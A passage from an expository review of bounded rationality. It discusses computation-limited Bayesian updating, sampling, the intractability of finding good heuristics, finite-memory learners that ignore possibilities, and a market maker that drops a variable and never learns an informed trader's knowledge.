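The third program is the best of these, even though it sometimes gives a wrong answer that an exhaustive search would eventually have corrected. If the market maker had an hour instead of a second, the environment would be sparse, and the best program would give the same answers as an ideal Bayesian.

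Bounded optimality applies to programs because a designer chooses a program once and the agent then uses it for many decisions, without having to work out each time whether the heuristic is worth using. Russell and Subramanian also mention a result from game theory in which limits on the players change which strategies are stable. Two unbounded players who play the Prisoner's Dilemma for a known number of rounds will both defect throughout. If each player is a simple machine whose number of memory states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate.

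Finding the best program can be very difficult. Russell and Subramanian show how to do it for a simple class of machines in a broad class of environments with deadlines, using an automated mail-sorting facility as an example. For harder cases, they define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, when run on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do at least as well as the best program on the original machine for all sufficiently complex problems. This makes it easier to prove that a program is good, but the constant factor could be too large for an agent with a real deadline.

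In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) apply a similar standard to the human mind. They treat human thinking as the optimal use of limited computational resources, so the best way to think is the one with the highest reward after subtracting its computational cost.

### Updating by less than the full amount

Zhu, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating*, derive an answer by assuming that an agent wants to get close to the exact posterior but pays a cost for changing its mind. Call the agent's prior q₀, the exact posterior p and its new belief q. The distance from q to p is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

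D(q, p) = Σ q ln(q/p),

where the sum runs over the hypotheses. It is zero when the two beliefs are the same and grows as they move apart. The agent chooses q to minimise

D(q, p) + λ D(q, q₀),

where λ (lambda) is the cost of moving one unit away from the prior. Writing out both terms and combining the logarithms gives

(1 + λ) Σ q ln[ q / (p^(1/(1+λ)) × q₀^(λ/(1+λ))) ].

This is smallest when q is proportional to the expression it is divided by. The exact posterior p is itself proportional to the prior times the likelihood L, the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. Substituting this for p makes the two powers of q₀ add up to 1, which leaves

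q ∝ L^(1/(1+λ)) × q₀.

The agent therefore uses its prior in full but gives the evidence less weight. If changing beliefs uses no resources, λ is zero and the formula is Bayes' rule. As λ grows, the evidence has less effect.

The table below applies the rule to two cases. In the first, a bag is equally likely to hold 70% or 30% red chips, and the agent draws red chips from it, putting each one back. The second is the patient from the first section, who has a 2.5% prior probability of disease and tests positive.

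| λ | Power on the likelihood | Mostly red bag, after one red chip | Mostly red bag, after three red chips | Patient is sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Bayes' rule) | 1 | 70% | 93% | 33% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 60% | 78% | 10% |
| 3 | 1/4 | 55% | 65% | 5% |

Psychologists have run experiments with bags of chips since the 1960s, and have often found that people revise their beliefs too little, a tendency they call conservatism. Zhu and colleagues tested their rule on Daniel Benjamin's 2019 meta-analysis of these experiments, estimating the powers on the likelihood and the prior. Bayes' rule requires both powers to be 1. Zhu and colleagues' rule also requires a power of 1 on the prior, but allows any power between 0 and 1 on the likelihood.

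| Data | Power on the likelihood | Power on the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Published regressions from eight papers | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Their own reanalysis of four papers | 0.33 | 0.95 |

A power of 0.47 corresponds to a λ of about 1.1. Someone who gave the evidence that much weight would be about 77% confident after seeing three red chips, when they should be 93%.

The fit is good, but people seem to underweight their earlier beliefs slightly, which the rule doesn't predict. The 95% confidence interval for the prior's exponent in the published regressions is 0.88 to 0.91. The low exponent on the likelihood is weak support for the theory, because λ can be chosen to match any value between 0 and 1. Better support comes from the finding that people gave evidence less weight when it carried more information. Zhu and colleagues' model reproduces this if people have a fixed budget for changing their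 beliefs.

Conservatism might also arise because people misjudge the likelihoods, have trouble combining several pieces of evidence, or avoid giving extreme answers. Zhu and colleagues find that children's answers get closer to Bayes' rule as they get older, and that their model produces the same pattern if thinking takes less effort with age. But they assumed this drop in effort and did not measure it.

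These results probably have little to do with how hard Bayesian updating is. An experiment with two bags is about as sparse as an environment can be, since the exact answer takes a few multiplications and a division. The model's penalty for updating depends on how far the agent's beliefs move, whereas the computation needed for exact inference depends on the number of variables and how they are connected. Moving from 50% to 70% would incur the same penalty with two possible states as with 2¹⁰⁰.

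Following the rule literally wouldn't save the agent any computation, because it would have to know the exact likelihoods, which are often the hardest part to compute, and then raise them to a power. Zhu and colleagues intend the rule to describe the beliefs an agent ends up with when it approximates Bayes' rule and stops early. They expect it to hold for many approximation methods, as long as more computation moves beliefs further from the prior. In the journal version, also called *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating* (*Psychological Review*, 2026), Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths develop this argument and report that the theory's predictions agree with those of several models of how people approximate Bayesian inference.

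### Sampling instead of calculating

Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, suggests that the mind works by sampling. On this view, a person who thinks rain is 70% likely tends to imagine rain about 70% of the time when they consider what the day will be like, and doesn't have the number 0.7 stored anywhere. Icard uses this idea in what he calls boundedly rational analysis, a method of explaining how people think by working out what would work well for an agent with their limits and goals.

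He judges an inference by how much it helps the agent reach its goal. A waiter who brings three dishes to a table of three, and learns who ordered the first two, will conclude that the third person ordered the last dish. Countless other conclusions follow from the same information, but the waiter needs this one to serve the dish.

If samples are costly, the agent may do best with only a few. Suppose one of two hypotheses has an exact posterior of 70%. The agent draws samples from the posterior and chooses the hypothesis that comes up most often. A correct choice earns 100 points, and each sample costs one or two points:

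| Samples | Chance of a correct choice | Average points if a sample costs 1 | Average points if a sample costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% | 57.0 | 56.0 |
| 3 | 61.4% | 58.4 | 55.4 |
| 5 | 63.5% | 58.5 | 53.5 |
| 11 | 66.9% | 55.9 | 44.9 |

An agent that knew the exact posterior would be right 70% of the time. With a penalty of one point per sample, the best number of samples is five, and with a penalty of two points it is one. An observer might think an agent that chose after one sample was careless or irrational, even though taking one sample is the best choice under the two-point penalty.

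The weak point of this argument is its assumption that each sample takes a small, fixed amount of computation. Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, objects that drawing independent samples from the posterior often takes as much computation as computing the posterior exactly. He adds that approximating the Bayesian ideal isn't always the best use of limited resources, and cites work by Icard in which non-Bayesian heuristics do better than approximate Bayesian inference with the same resources.

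In Davis's example, an observer watches a shopper walk through a mall and wants to predict the shopper's next step. In the observer's model, the shopper has k sub-goals, such as items to buy, and each has M possible values. To predict exactly, the observer considers all Mᵏ combinations. The observer can instead use the simple sampling method from earlier, discarding simulated shoppers until one takes the observed path. If the path has probability P, getting one sample takes 1/P simulations on average, and each simulation involves k random choices for the sub-goals plus one for each step.

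With ten values per sub-goal and a path of ten steps, the costs might be:

| Sub-goals | Probability of the path | Exact calculation | Average cost of one sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in a million | 1,000 combinations | 13 million random choices |
| 10 | 1 in a thousand | 10 billion combinations | 20,000 random choices |

In the first case, drawing a single sample takes thousands of times more computation than the exact calculation. In the second, it takes far less. Exact calculation gets slower with more sub-goals, and this kind of sampling gets slower with more surprising evidence. More sophisticated sampling methods waste fewer simulations, but their samples are usually biased or depend on each other.

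Davis argues that an agent should choose its model of the situation together with its method of calculation. The observer could ignore sub-goals and memorise how often shoppers take each next step after each path. Each prediction would then take a single look-up, but the observer would need a lot of memory and data, and would have to start again in a different mall. A model with goals takes longer to use but carries over to other places. Imposing a d-bound is the same kind of choice, because the agent simplifies its model so that it can apply Bayes' rule exactly.

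### Is a good set of heuristics any easier to find?

Gerd Gigerenzer and other psychologists have proposed that people have an "adaptive toolbox" of heuristics, each suited to certain situations. They call a heuristic ecologically rational if it fits the environment where people use it. One of their arguments for heuristics is that Bayesian inference is intractable, citing theorems by Cooper and by Dagum and Luby. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, reply that putting together a good toolbox is intractable too.

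In their model, a situation is a list of events that are present or absent, and in each situation some actions are satisfactory. A heuristic checks a few events in a fixed order and takes the action attached to the first one that matches. If none matches, it takes a default action. For example, someone might trust a stranger who smiles and otherwise keep their distance. A toolbox contains several such heuristics, plus another of the same form that selects which to use. The toolbox's ecological rationality is the share of situations in which it picks a satisfactory action.

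Applying a toolbox is fast, but Rich and colleagues prove that finding one of limited size that reaches a given level of ecological rationality is NP-hard. With ten actions, there are about 4 × 10⁴⁵ possible toolboxes for an environment with ten events and 3 × 10¹⁹⁸ for one with a hundred. The proof is needed because a large number of candidates doesn't by itself make a search hard, as the shortest-route problem showed.

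In a simple case, the difficulty lies in choosing what to check. Suppose an animal should flee from many kinds of danger and otherwise stay where it is. Each danger comes with some of a hundred warning signs, none of which appears when the animal is safe. If the animal can check only ten signs, it needs ten that include at least one sign of every danger. Checking them is trivial once they are chosen, but choosing them is a covering problem of a kind that is NP-hard in general.

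Rich and colleagues also show that the problem is still NP-hard if a good toolbox is certain to exist, if the toolbox contains only one heuristic, or if there are only two actions. Repairing a good toolbox after a single event, situation or action changes is NP-hard too. If each repair were easy, one could build a toolbox for any environment by starting with a tiny environment, adding one piece at a time, and repairing the toolbox after each addition. A small change in the environment can require completely reorganising the toolbox, so a process that makes only small improvements may get stuck.

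They also state that the result holds for any required level of ecological rationality above zero, but this needs some qualification. If there are ten actions and every situation has at least one satisfactory action, some single action must be satisfactory in at least a tenth of situations. An agent can find that action by counting and always take it. The hard cases with very low requirements must therefore involve many actions, or situations in which no action is satisfactory.

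Defenders of ecological rationality can reply that heuristics do work. People and dogs catch flying objects without calculating trajectories, by running so that the angle of their gaze stays constant. Evolution could have found such heuristics by trial and error, and the environments where this is hard may never have occurred. Rich and colleagues answer that researchers have hand-picked the successful examples, which cover only a small part of human thinking. Luck isn't a good explanation either, because people would have had to be lucky again each time their environment changed. Random trial and error also faces the same limits as other methods, under standard assumptions in complexity theory.

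They accept that real environments may be easier than the worst case, and want researchers to identify what makes them so. For heuristics, as for Bayesian updating, the theorems therefore leave open whether an agent will ever meet a hard case. Saying that people use heuristics doesn't by itself explain how they cope with a rich environment, since we would still need to know how they came to have the right ones. But the theorem is no objection to using a good heuristic that one already has, such as a reliable rule that a trader learns from a colleague without repeating the search that produced it.

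The difficulty extends beyond toolboxes. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that people don't have to find the best way to use their limited resources, because evolution has mostly done it for them. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) prove in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* that evolving a mind that uses its resources in the best way is also intractable, as is evolving a mind made entirely of specialised modules. Evolving a mind that maximises expected utility by exhaustive search is tractable, because a short program can carry out the search, but that mind would be far too slow to survive in a rich environment. Either the agent or the process that shapes it must therefore do the hard computation, unless the environment has some structure that makes the problem easier.

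### Deciding how to decide

An agent with several procedures must also decide which one to use, and this takes computation. Thorstad's example is a person deciding how much to save for retirement. They could pick an amount, or first choose a method for working it out. They could also choose among ways of choosing a method, and so on. Each level seems to improve on the one below, so it isn't clear where a rational agent should stop. Lin points out in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* that in daily life we always do stop, and that the problem is to explain what makes this rational.

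Part of the answer is that further levels soon stop being worth the effort. If an analyst spends an hour comparing methods and saves a minute on each valuation, she recovers the hour after 60 valuations. Someone who has only one asset to value should start right away. Thorstad agrees that the effort of going up a level rises quickly while the benefits shrink. But calculating exactly when to stop would add another level.

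Some theorists have tried to solve the problem mathematically. One approach is to extend the series of decision problems to infinity and prove that it converges to a final problem, which includes every possible way of deliberating. Another is to look for an action that rational deliberation would lead to from every level above a certain point. Thorstad doubts that either describes the situation of a bounded agent, which already struggles with the first few levels. He also cites a result by Philippe Mongin in which a solution exists only if the agent's method of deliberating leads to the same action in every state of the world, which means the agent would ignore all evidence.

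Both approaches assume that an action is rational if it results from a rational way of deliberating, an idea that goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. Thorstad argues against this assumption with a puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. They have used a shortcut that treats "$1.00 more than the ball" as "$1.00".

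Getting the puzzle wrong doesn't show that people were wrong to rely on shortcuts. Checking every quick answer would take too much effort, so a sensible policy will let some errors through. There is also evidence that these people are aware they might be mistaken. Thorstad concludes that their answer can be irrational even if they managed their thinking well. That couldn't be true if the rationality of an answer depended entirely on the process behind it.

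Thorstad therefore proposes level separation, which separately evaluates actions, ways of deliberating, and ways of choosing how to deliberate. Booking the $149 hotel room can be a mistake even though satisficing was a reasonable way to look for a room. Level separation also removes much of the reason for the regress. If the rationality of a decision doesn't depend on the level above it, the saver can make a good decision without first justifying their method or how they chose it. Similarly, imposing a d-bound may be the best procedure available to a trader facing a deadline, but the trader may still end up with a belief that the full evidence doesn't support.

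## How does the best way of learning change as the world outgrows the learner?

The last section described bounded optimality, which requires an agent to run the best program for its machine. The agent there had limited time, but the standard also applies to agents with limited memory. Leung studies a learner that can remember only a fixed number of things, and asks how its best way of learning changes as the number of possible states of the world grows.

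### A learner with a few memory states

In Leung's model, the world is in one of N possible states and stays there. The learner has a prior over these states and receives an endless series of signals whose probabilities depend on the true state. In each period, the learner takes an action and earns a payoff if the action matches the true state.

The learner is a finite automaton with M memory states, and from one signal to the next it remembers only which memory state it is in. A transition rule, which may involve chance, sets its next memory state based on the current one and the new signal. A decision rule assigns an action to each memory state. Leung judges the learner by its long-run average payoff. An ideal Bayesian would eventually be almost certain of the true state of the world, so a bounded agent's loss is how far it falls short of always being right.

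The simplest case has two states and two memory states. Suppose an asset is equally likely to be undervalued or overvalued. Good news is I times as likely if it is undervalued as if it is overvalued, and the reverse holds for bad news. I is the likelihood ratio of a signal. The best the learner can do is remember the latest piece of news and act on it, which gives an error rate of

1 / (1 + I).

With I = 2, the learner is wrong a third of the time, however much news it has received.

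A third memory state helps. The learner can arrange the three in a row (low, middle and high), moving up after good news and down after bad. It knows least when it is in the middle, so it should spend little time there. It can do this by being stubborn at the two ends, where it responds to contrary news only with a small probability δ. If the asset is undervalued, the times it spends in the high, middle and low states are then in the proportion

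I/δ : 1 : 1/(Iδ).

With I = 2, and a coin toss to choose the action in the middle, the error rates are:

| Chance of responding to contrary news at an end (δ) | Long-run error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28.6% |
| 0.1 | 21.2% |
| 0.01 | 20.1% |
| 0 | 33.3% |

As δ shrinks, the error approaches 1/(1 + I²), or 20%. But a learner that never responds in the end memory states gets stuck after its first piece of news, and does no better than it would with only two states.

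*Learning with Finite Memory* (Hellman and Cover, 1970) solved the problem for two hypotheses and any number of memory states, M. When the hypotheses are equally likely and the strongest signal for each has the same likelihood ratio, I, the lowest possible error is 1/(1 + I^(M−1)). In general no rule reaches this limit, because reducing δ, the probability of leaving an extreme memory state, always lowers the error until δ becomes zero. Rules that come close to the limit have to randomise.

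A well-designed rule uses memory far better than a record of recent events does. Eight memory states are enough to store the last three pieces of news. With I = 2, a learner that follows the majority of those three is wrong 26% of the time, while the best rules for eight states are wrong about 0.8% of the time.

### Biases that come from using memory well

Wilson (2003), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, considers a learner that must make a single decision at an unknown time, probably far in the future. There are again two hypotheses. Under the best rule, the learner again ignores nearly all contrary evidence once it reaches an end, even though it may be far from certain, so to an observer it seems to have a confirmation bias.

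The learner's confidence is also wrong by Bayesian standards. With five memory states and I = 2, it starts in the middle state, and one piece of good news moves it up a step. In the long run, the hypothesis "undervalued" is true 80% of the time that the learner is in that state, so its confidence there is 80%. A Bayesian with the same evidence would be only 67% confident. After two pieces of good news, the learner is in the top state and 94% confident, while the Bayesian is 80% confident. The learner can't go any higher, so after ten pieces of good news and no bad news it is still 94% confident, when it should be 99.9% confident.

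Wilson shows that when signals vary in strength, the best long-run rule responds only to the strongest evidence on each side. But the long-run standard leaves out how long learning takes. Suppose that ordinary news favours the truth by two to one, while one report in a million favours it by ten to one. With three memory states, a learner that waits for the rare reports can get its error down to about 1%, compared with 20% for one that follows ordinary news. But the learner that waits would see about a million signals before it learned anything. Wilson points out that the rule is a poor one for a learner who expects to decide soon.

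### When ignoring a possibility pays

With more than two hypotheses, the learner also has to decide how to divide its memory among them. Most of the early work on finite automata dealt with two hypotheses. *Multiple Hypothesis Testing by Finite Memory Algorithms* (Yakowitz, 1974) showed that small automata could handle more, and that one memory state per hypothesis was often enough by the standard of success used at the time.

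Leung's three-state example shows that one memory state per hypothesis may not be the best use of memory. Suppose states A, B and C are equally likely, and each has its own signal, which is I times as likely in that state as in either of the others. The learner has three memory states. It could use one for each possibility and always act on the latest signal, in which case it is right with probability

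I / (I + 2).

Or it could ignore C altogether and use all three memory states to tell A from B, as in the example with the asset. It is then always wrong when C is true, but does better when A or B is true, and its overall chance of being right approaches

(2/3) × I² / (1 + I²).

At I = 2, the learner gets 0.5 by attending to all three states and 0.533 by ignoring one. Ignoring one is better when 2I(I + 2) > 3(1 + I²), which simplifies to (I − 1)(I − 3) < 0. This holds exactly when I is between 1 and 3.

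If signals are strong, a single one is good evidence and the learner needs little memory to use it, so ignoring one of the three possibilities would lose more accuracy than it gained. If signals are weak, the learner has to combine several to learn much, and it has enough memory to do this for only two possibilities. With I = 1, the signals carry no information, and both rules are right a third of the time.

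The same thing happens with four states and four memory states. Giving all the memory to two of the states beats attending to all four states when I is between 1 and about 2.73.

### The star-shaped rule

A learner with enough memory has no reason to ignore anything. Leung shows this with a star-shaped rule, which has one memory state at the centre and a branch for each possible state of the world. In the example with A, B and C, it works like this:

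1. The learner starts at the centre. If it receives the signal for A, it moves to the first memory state on A's branch, and likewise for B and C.
2. On A's branch, each further signal for A takes it one step outwards, and each signal for B or C takes it one step back towards the centre.
3. At the tip of the branch, it responds to contrary signals only with a small probability.
4. Anywhere on A's branch, it takes the action that is right for A.

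The learner reaches the tip of a branch only after a run of evidence in which signals for that branch's state outnumber the others by the length of the branch. Long branches therefore make mistakes rare. The learner spends most of its time at the tips, and if A is true, it is at the tip of A's branch far more often than at the others.

For N equally likely states with signals of this kind, and branches of length k, the chance of being right approaches

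Rᵏ / (Rᵏ + N − 1), where R = I(I + N − 2) / (N − 1).

With three states and I = 2, R is 3. The table compares the star with a rule that ignores one of the three states:

| Memory states (M) | Branch length | Star, attending to all three | Ignoring one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.593 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.818 | 0.656 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.931 | 0.665 |
| 13 | 4 | 0.976 | 0.667 |
| 16 | 5 | 0.992 | 0.667 |

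With three memory states, it was better to ignore one possible state of the world, but with four it is better to consider them all. From then on, a learner that ignores one state of the world can never be right more than two-thirds of the time, while every three memory states added cut the star's loss to roughly a third of its previous value.

The table also shows why N/M is a sensible measure of how big the world is for a learner. A star divides its memory among N branches, so each branch has about M/N memory states, which determines how much evidence the learner can accumulate for any one hypothesis. Ten memory states are plenty for two hypotheses but too few for twenty, so in Leung's terms the world is small in the first case and big in the second.

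### How the loss grows with the world

Leung's Proposition 1 generalises the pattern in the table. The loss relative to the Bayesian benchmark falls at least exponentially as M/N rises. So in a very small world, Bayes' rule approximates well what the best bounded learner achieves, even though the learner never computes a posterior.

Proposition 2 covers the case where the number of possible states of the world, N, grows in proportion to Mʰ, where M is the number of memory states. If h is less than 1, memory grows faster than the number of possible states and the loss vanishes. For example, with h = 1/2, a learner with 100 memory states might face 10 possible states, and one with 10,000 would face 100. The number of memory states per branch then rises from about 10 to about 100, which is more than enough because the branch length needed to outweigh the other N − 1 states grows only with the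 logarithm of N.

If h is 1 or more, the loss goes to 1 under Leung's assumptions, so the learner is almost always wrong. For example, suppose h = 2 and a learner with M memory states faces M² equally likely states of the world. The learner can choose among at most M actions, so it is right at most 1/M of the time.

With h = 1 the result is more surprising, because the learner has a memory state for every possibility. Suppose there are ten equally likely states, ten memory states and signals with I = 2. The learner can build a star for some of the possibilities and ignore the others:

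| States attended to, out of 10 | Chance of being right |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.279 |
| 4 | 0.281 |
| 9 | 0.198 |
| 10 (one memory state each, no centre) | 0.182 |

The best of these rules ignores six of the ten possibilities. With a hundred possibilities and a hundred memory states, the best star with branches of equal length ignores 84 possibilities and is right only about 14% of the time.

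The result for h of 1 or more depends on the assumptions. If one state remained likely however many others there were, the learner could always guess that state, and its loss would stay below 1. Leung therefore gives two versions of the result, and the loss goes to 1 only in the version with the stronger assumption. The result also depends on the signals, because if each one revealed the true state, a learner with as many memory states as there are possible states of the world would make no mistakes.

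### Which possibilities does the learner ignore?

When the number of possible states of the world (N) exceeds the number of memory states (M), the learner has to ignore at least N − M states of the world, since each memory state leads to one action. If the signals are equally good for all states, it should ignore the least likely ones. But the best choice also depends on how easily the learner can tell the remaining states apart, and this can lead it to ignore the most likely state.

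Suppose an asset has a 40% chance of being fairly priced, a 30% chance of being undervalued and a 30% chance of being overvalued. Each piece of news has a 50% chance of being good if the price is fair, 90% if the asset is undervalued and 10% if it is overvalued. A learner with two memory states can give only two of the three answers. If it remembers only the latest news, and answers "undervalued" when the news is good and "overvalued" when it is bad, it is right with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If it replaces one of these answers with "fairly priced", its probability of being right is at most about 0.53, by Hellman and Cover's formula. The best rule therefore never answers "fairly priced", even though that is the most likely answer at the outset.

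Leung uses this kind of ignorance to explain several well-known departures from Bayesian learning, including correlation neglect and persistent overconfidence. An investor who follows two analysts, for example, faces four possible states, because the asset may be good or bad and the analysts may work independently or copy each other. If the investor ignores the two states with copying, they will treat two identical reports as two separate pieces of evidence. Similarly, someone who ignores every state in which their ability is low will keep blaming failures on something else. In a big world, either habit can be part of the best available rule. The theory is testable, because it predicts that these habits are more common when problems are more complex or people's cognitive abilities are lower.

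This is a useful defence of some habits that look irrational, but not all of them. Ignoring copying is optimal for the investor only if a rule that takes it into account would do worse with the same memory. With four possible states and a few dozen memory states, a star would probably do better, in which case ignoring copying is a mistake.

### Disagreement that never ends

Two ideal Bayesians who start with the same prior and see the same signals always agree, but bounded learners may disagree even when each uses the best rule for its memory. In the pricing example, a learner with only one memory state has to give the same answer every time, and its best choice is "fairly priced", which is right 40% of the time. The learner with two memory states never gives that answer, so the two disagree in every period. Leung proves that learners with one and two memory states can disagree in this way.

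Even learners with the same amount of memory can disagree. In the example with A, B and C, ignoring any one state is equally good, so one learner may ignore A and another B. If A is true and I = 2, the learner that ignores B answers "A" about 80% of the time, while the learner that ignores A never does. In a small world, the two learners nearly always agree because both are nearly always right.

Wilson's learners can also move apart after seeing the same evidence, but for a different reason. Suppose two people each have five memory states, from 1 (sure that capital punishment doesn't deter crime) to 5 (sure that it does). One starts at 2 and the other at 4. Both read the same four studies in order. The first and fourth find that capital punishment doesn't deter crime, and the second and third find that it does. The person who starts at 2 moves to 1 after the first study and very probably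 stays there. The person who starts at 4 moves down to 3, then up to 5, and very probably stays there too, so both end up more convinced of what they already believed.

The two people disagree because they started in different places. Each eventually leaves the end they are stuck at, and in the long run their starting point doesn't affect how much time they spend in each memory state. In Leung's examples, by contrast, the learners follow different rules, so more evidence doesn't bring them together.

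### Memory and time are different limits

Big worlds resemble rich environments, since both present a bounded agent with more possibilities than it can handle. But the agent runs out of time in a rich environment and memory in a big world, and one can happen without the other.

By Leung's measure, the earlier market with 40 two-valued variables is a small world for any computer, though it is rich for a market maker who has one second to quote a price. The market has 2⁴⁰ possible states, or about a trillion. A star with a thousand memory states for each of these would need about 2⁵⁰ memory states, but a computer needs only 50 bits, or about seven bytes, to record which one it is in.

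Memory can also be the constraint when the computation is easy. In the example with three possible states and three memory states, applying Bayes' rule to a new signal takes a few multiplications and a division, so the environment is sparse for almost anyone, but the learner can't store the result.

Leung's M covers only what the learner carries over from one signal to the next, not the memory needed to store the transition rule or the time needed to apply it. The market maker's seven bytes would be useless without a quick way to work out which of a trillion states a new signal supports, and working that out could be as hard as the original updating problem. So the star-shaped rule gets a learner close to the Bayesian benchmark in a small world only if each step is easy to compute.

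Dropping a state also differs from dropping a variable. An agent that imposes a d-bound merges some states without ruling any out, whereas Leung's learner never acts as if an ignored state were true, whatever the evidence.

The biggest difference is that Leung assumes the learner uses the best possible rule, while Bhattacharya's agents have to find a workable procedure for themselves, and much of his argument is about how hard this is. Leung describes the problem of characterising the best rule in general as intractable, because the set of possible rules is large and the payoff isn't a well-behaved function of the rule. In the table of values for δ, for example, the payoff improves steadily as δ falls towards zero and then drops suddenly at zero, so a search that works by small improvements can end right next to the drop. This isn't a proof of hardness like Cooper's for Bayesian networks,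 but it is odd to assume that a learner that can't keep track of more than three things has solved a problem that Leung describes as intractable.

The assumption that the learner has found the best rule matters less in small worlds, because a star is simple to describe and lets the learner do nearly as well as an ideal Bayesian. In big worlds the learner has to work out which possibilities to ignore, and the answer depends on the details of the priors and signals. The assumption is therefore least plausible in big worlds, where the model's predictions are most distinctive.

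Chatterjee and Hu (2021) study a finite automaton that gathers evidence and decides when to stop. They look for simplifications that give a satisfactory outcome when optimal Bayesian analysis is infeasible. Their automaton ignores some of its information, as Leung's and Wilson's do. It also keeps the same rule across environments that differ only slightly, so a bounded agent would have fewer rules to find.

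## What happens in markets and groups when learners drop variables?

Leung's model has a single learner, so nobody else gains when it makes a mistake. In a market, traders learn from each other's orders, and a trader who understands more can profit from another's mistake. In Bhattacharya's example, mentioned earlier, which is an extreme case, a market maker drops one variable and never learns what an informed trader knows.

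### How trading usually reveals information

A market maker is a firm that offers to buy an asset at one price, the bid, and sell it at a higher price, the ask. Some of its customers may know more about the asset than it does. In a classic 1985 model, Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom assume that the market maker protects itself by treating each order as evidence.

Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. One trader in five knows the value and trades on it, and the rest buy or sell at random. A randomly chosen trader therefore buys with probability 0.6 if the asset is worth 1, and 0.4 if it is worth 0. By Bayes' rule, the asset's expected value is 0.6 after a purchase and 0.4 after a sale, so the market maker sets its ask at 0.6 and its bid at 0.4. After one purchase it raises them to about 0.69 and 0.5. Once purchases outnumber sales by ten, the market maker believes with 98%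 probability that the asset is worth 1, because the informed traders' orders have revealed what they know.

If every customer were informed, the market maker would set its bid at 0 and its ask at 1, and nobody would gain from trading. In all these cases, the market maker has to know how likely its customers are to be informed. Bhattacharya asks how a real market maker could learn this from past data.

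### A market maker that never learns

In his example, an asset's value depends on three public variables: growth, regulation and supply. Each is 0 (low) or 1 (high). The rule comes from a De Bruijn sequence, a repeating list of digits in which every possible run of a given length appears exactly once per cycle. The one he uses is

0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, and then the same again.

Each group of three digits gives growth, regulation and supply, in that order, and the next digit is the asset's value. The asset is worth 1 for 000 (all three variables low), 001, 011 and 110, and 0 for the other four combinations.

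The informed trader knows the rule. They buy whenever the value is 1 and sell whenever it is 0. To save computing time, the market maker imposes a d-bound of 2 and drops growth:

| Regulation, supply | Value if growth is low | Value if growth is high | Chance of a high value, ignoring growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

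The market maker searches its database for signs that this customer is informed. Whatever the levels of regulation and supply, the customer has bought half the time and sold half the time, like someone trading at random. So the market maker sets both its bid and ask at 0.5. The informed trader earns 0.5 on every trade, and the price never moves. This is Bhattacharya's Proposition 4, and he concludes in Corollary 2 that some information never enters market prices. He adds that because de Bruijn sequences exist for runs of any length, the market maker will miss some information however high it sets its d-bound.

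### Which variable does the market maker drop?

The result depends on the market maker dropping growth. If it drops regulation instead, the asset is always worth 1 when growth is low and supply is high, and always worth 0 when both are high, so half the cases are still predictable. Dropping supply also leaves half the cases predictable.

| Variables kept | Cases in which the value is certain | Best guess is right |
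|---|---|---|
| Regulation and supply | none | 50% |
| Growth and supply | half | 75% |
| Growth and regulation | half | 75% |
| Growth only | none | 75% |

A market maker that kept only growth would guess right more often than one that kept only the other two variables. So a market maker with a lower d-bound can predict better than one with a higher d-bound, even though it distinguishes fewer states by Bhattacharya's measure.

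For some other rules, it makes no difference which variable the market maker drops. If the asset is worth 1 when an odd number of the three variables are high, dropping any one of them leaves even odds everywhere, as with the parity rule in the earlier section on finding structure. But such rules are rare. Of the 256 ways to assign values of 0 or 1 to the eight combinations, 16 leave even odds everywhere when the market maker drops growth, and only two, parity and its opposite, do so whichever variable the market maker drops. With five variables, dropping a given one leaves even odds everywhere in only one rule out of 65,536.

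The example also needs growth to be high exactly half the time. If growth were low 70% of the time, the asset's value would be 1 in 70% of the cases with low regulation and low supply, and the market maker would see this in its table. Bhattacharya calls the example pathological, and these calculations support that description. The example proves that dropping a variable can hide all of an informed trader's knowledge, but it gives no reason to expect this to happen often.

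### Would the market maker notice its losses?

A market maker trading at 0.5 would lose half its trades with a random customer, but it loses every trade with the informed trader. The chance of losing twenty in a row to a random customer is about one in a million, so the market maker would soon have good reason to suspect that this customer knows something.

The market maker could also compare the customer's past orders with what the asset turned out to be worth. Every purchase came before a value of 1 and every sale before a value of 0. This comparison uses only two variables, and growth isn't one of them. The market maker in the example instead checks whether regulation and supply predict the orders. This is a poor test for informed trading, because a customer with private information unrelated to any public variable would also pass it.

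To rule this out, the example has to assume that the market maker never sees or never uses the asset's value. Bhattacharya's general model hides one variable from the learner, and he mentions that this could be other players' payoffs. If the hidden variable is the asset's value, the market maker can't compare it with orders. But the market maker must also be unable to work out its own profits, which is hard to believe of a trading firm.

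Losses are harder to notice when informed traders are rare. If one customer in a hundred is informed and the rest trade at random, the market maker loses an average of 0.005 per trade, while each trade gains or loses 0.5. It would need about 38,000 trades to distinguish the average loss from chance at the 95% level. If one in five is informed, about a hundred trades are enough. Once it notices the loss, it can protect itself by setting its ask above its bid, without discovering the rule. Orders would then move its prices in the usual way.

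The example would also fail if a rival market maker kept the growth variable, because its public quotes would reveal the asset's value. So Proposition 4 requires that no one who sets prices in the market uses the missing variable or learns from results.

### When can a trader predict prices?

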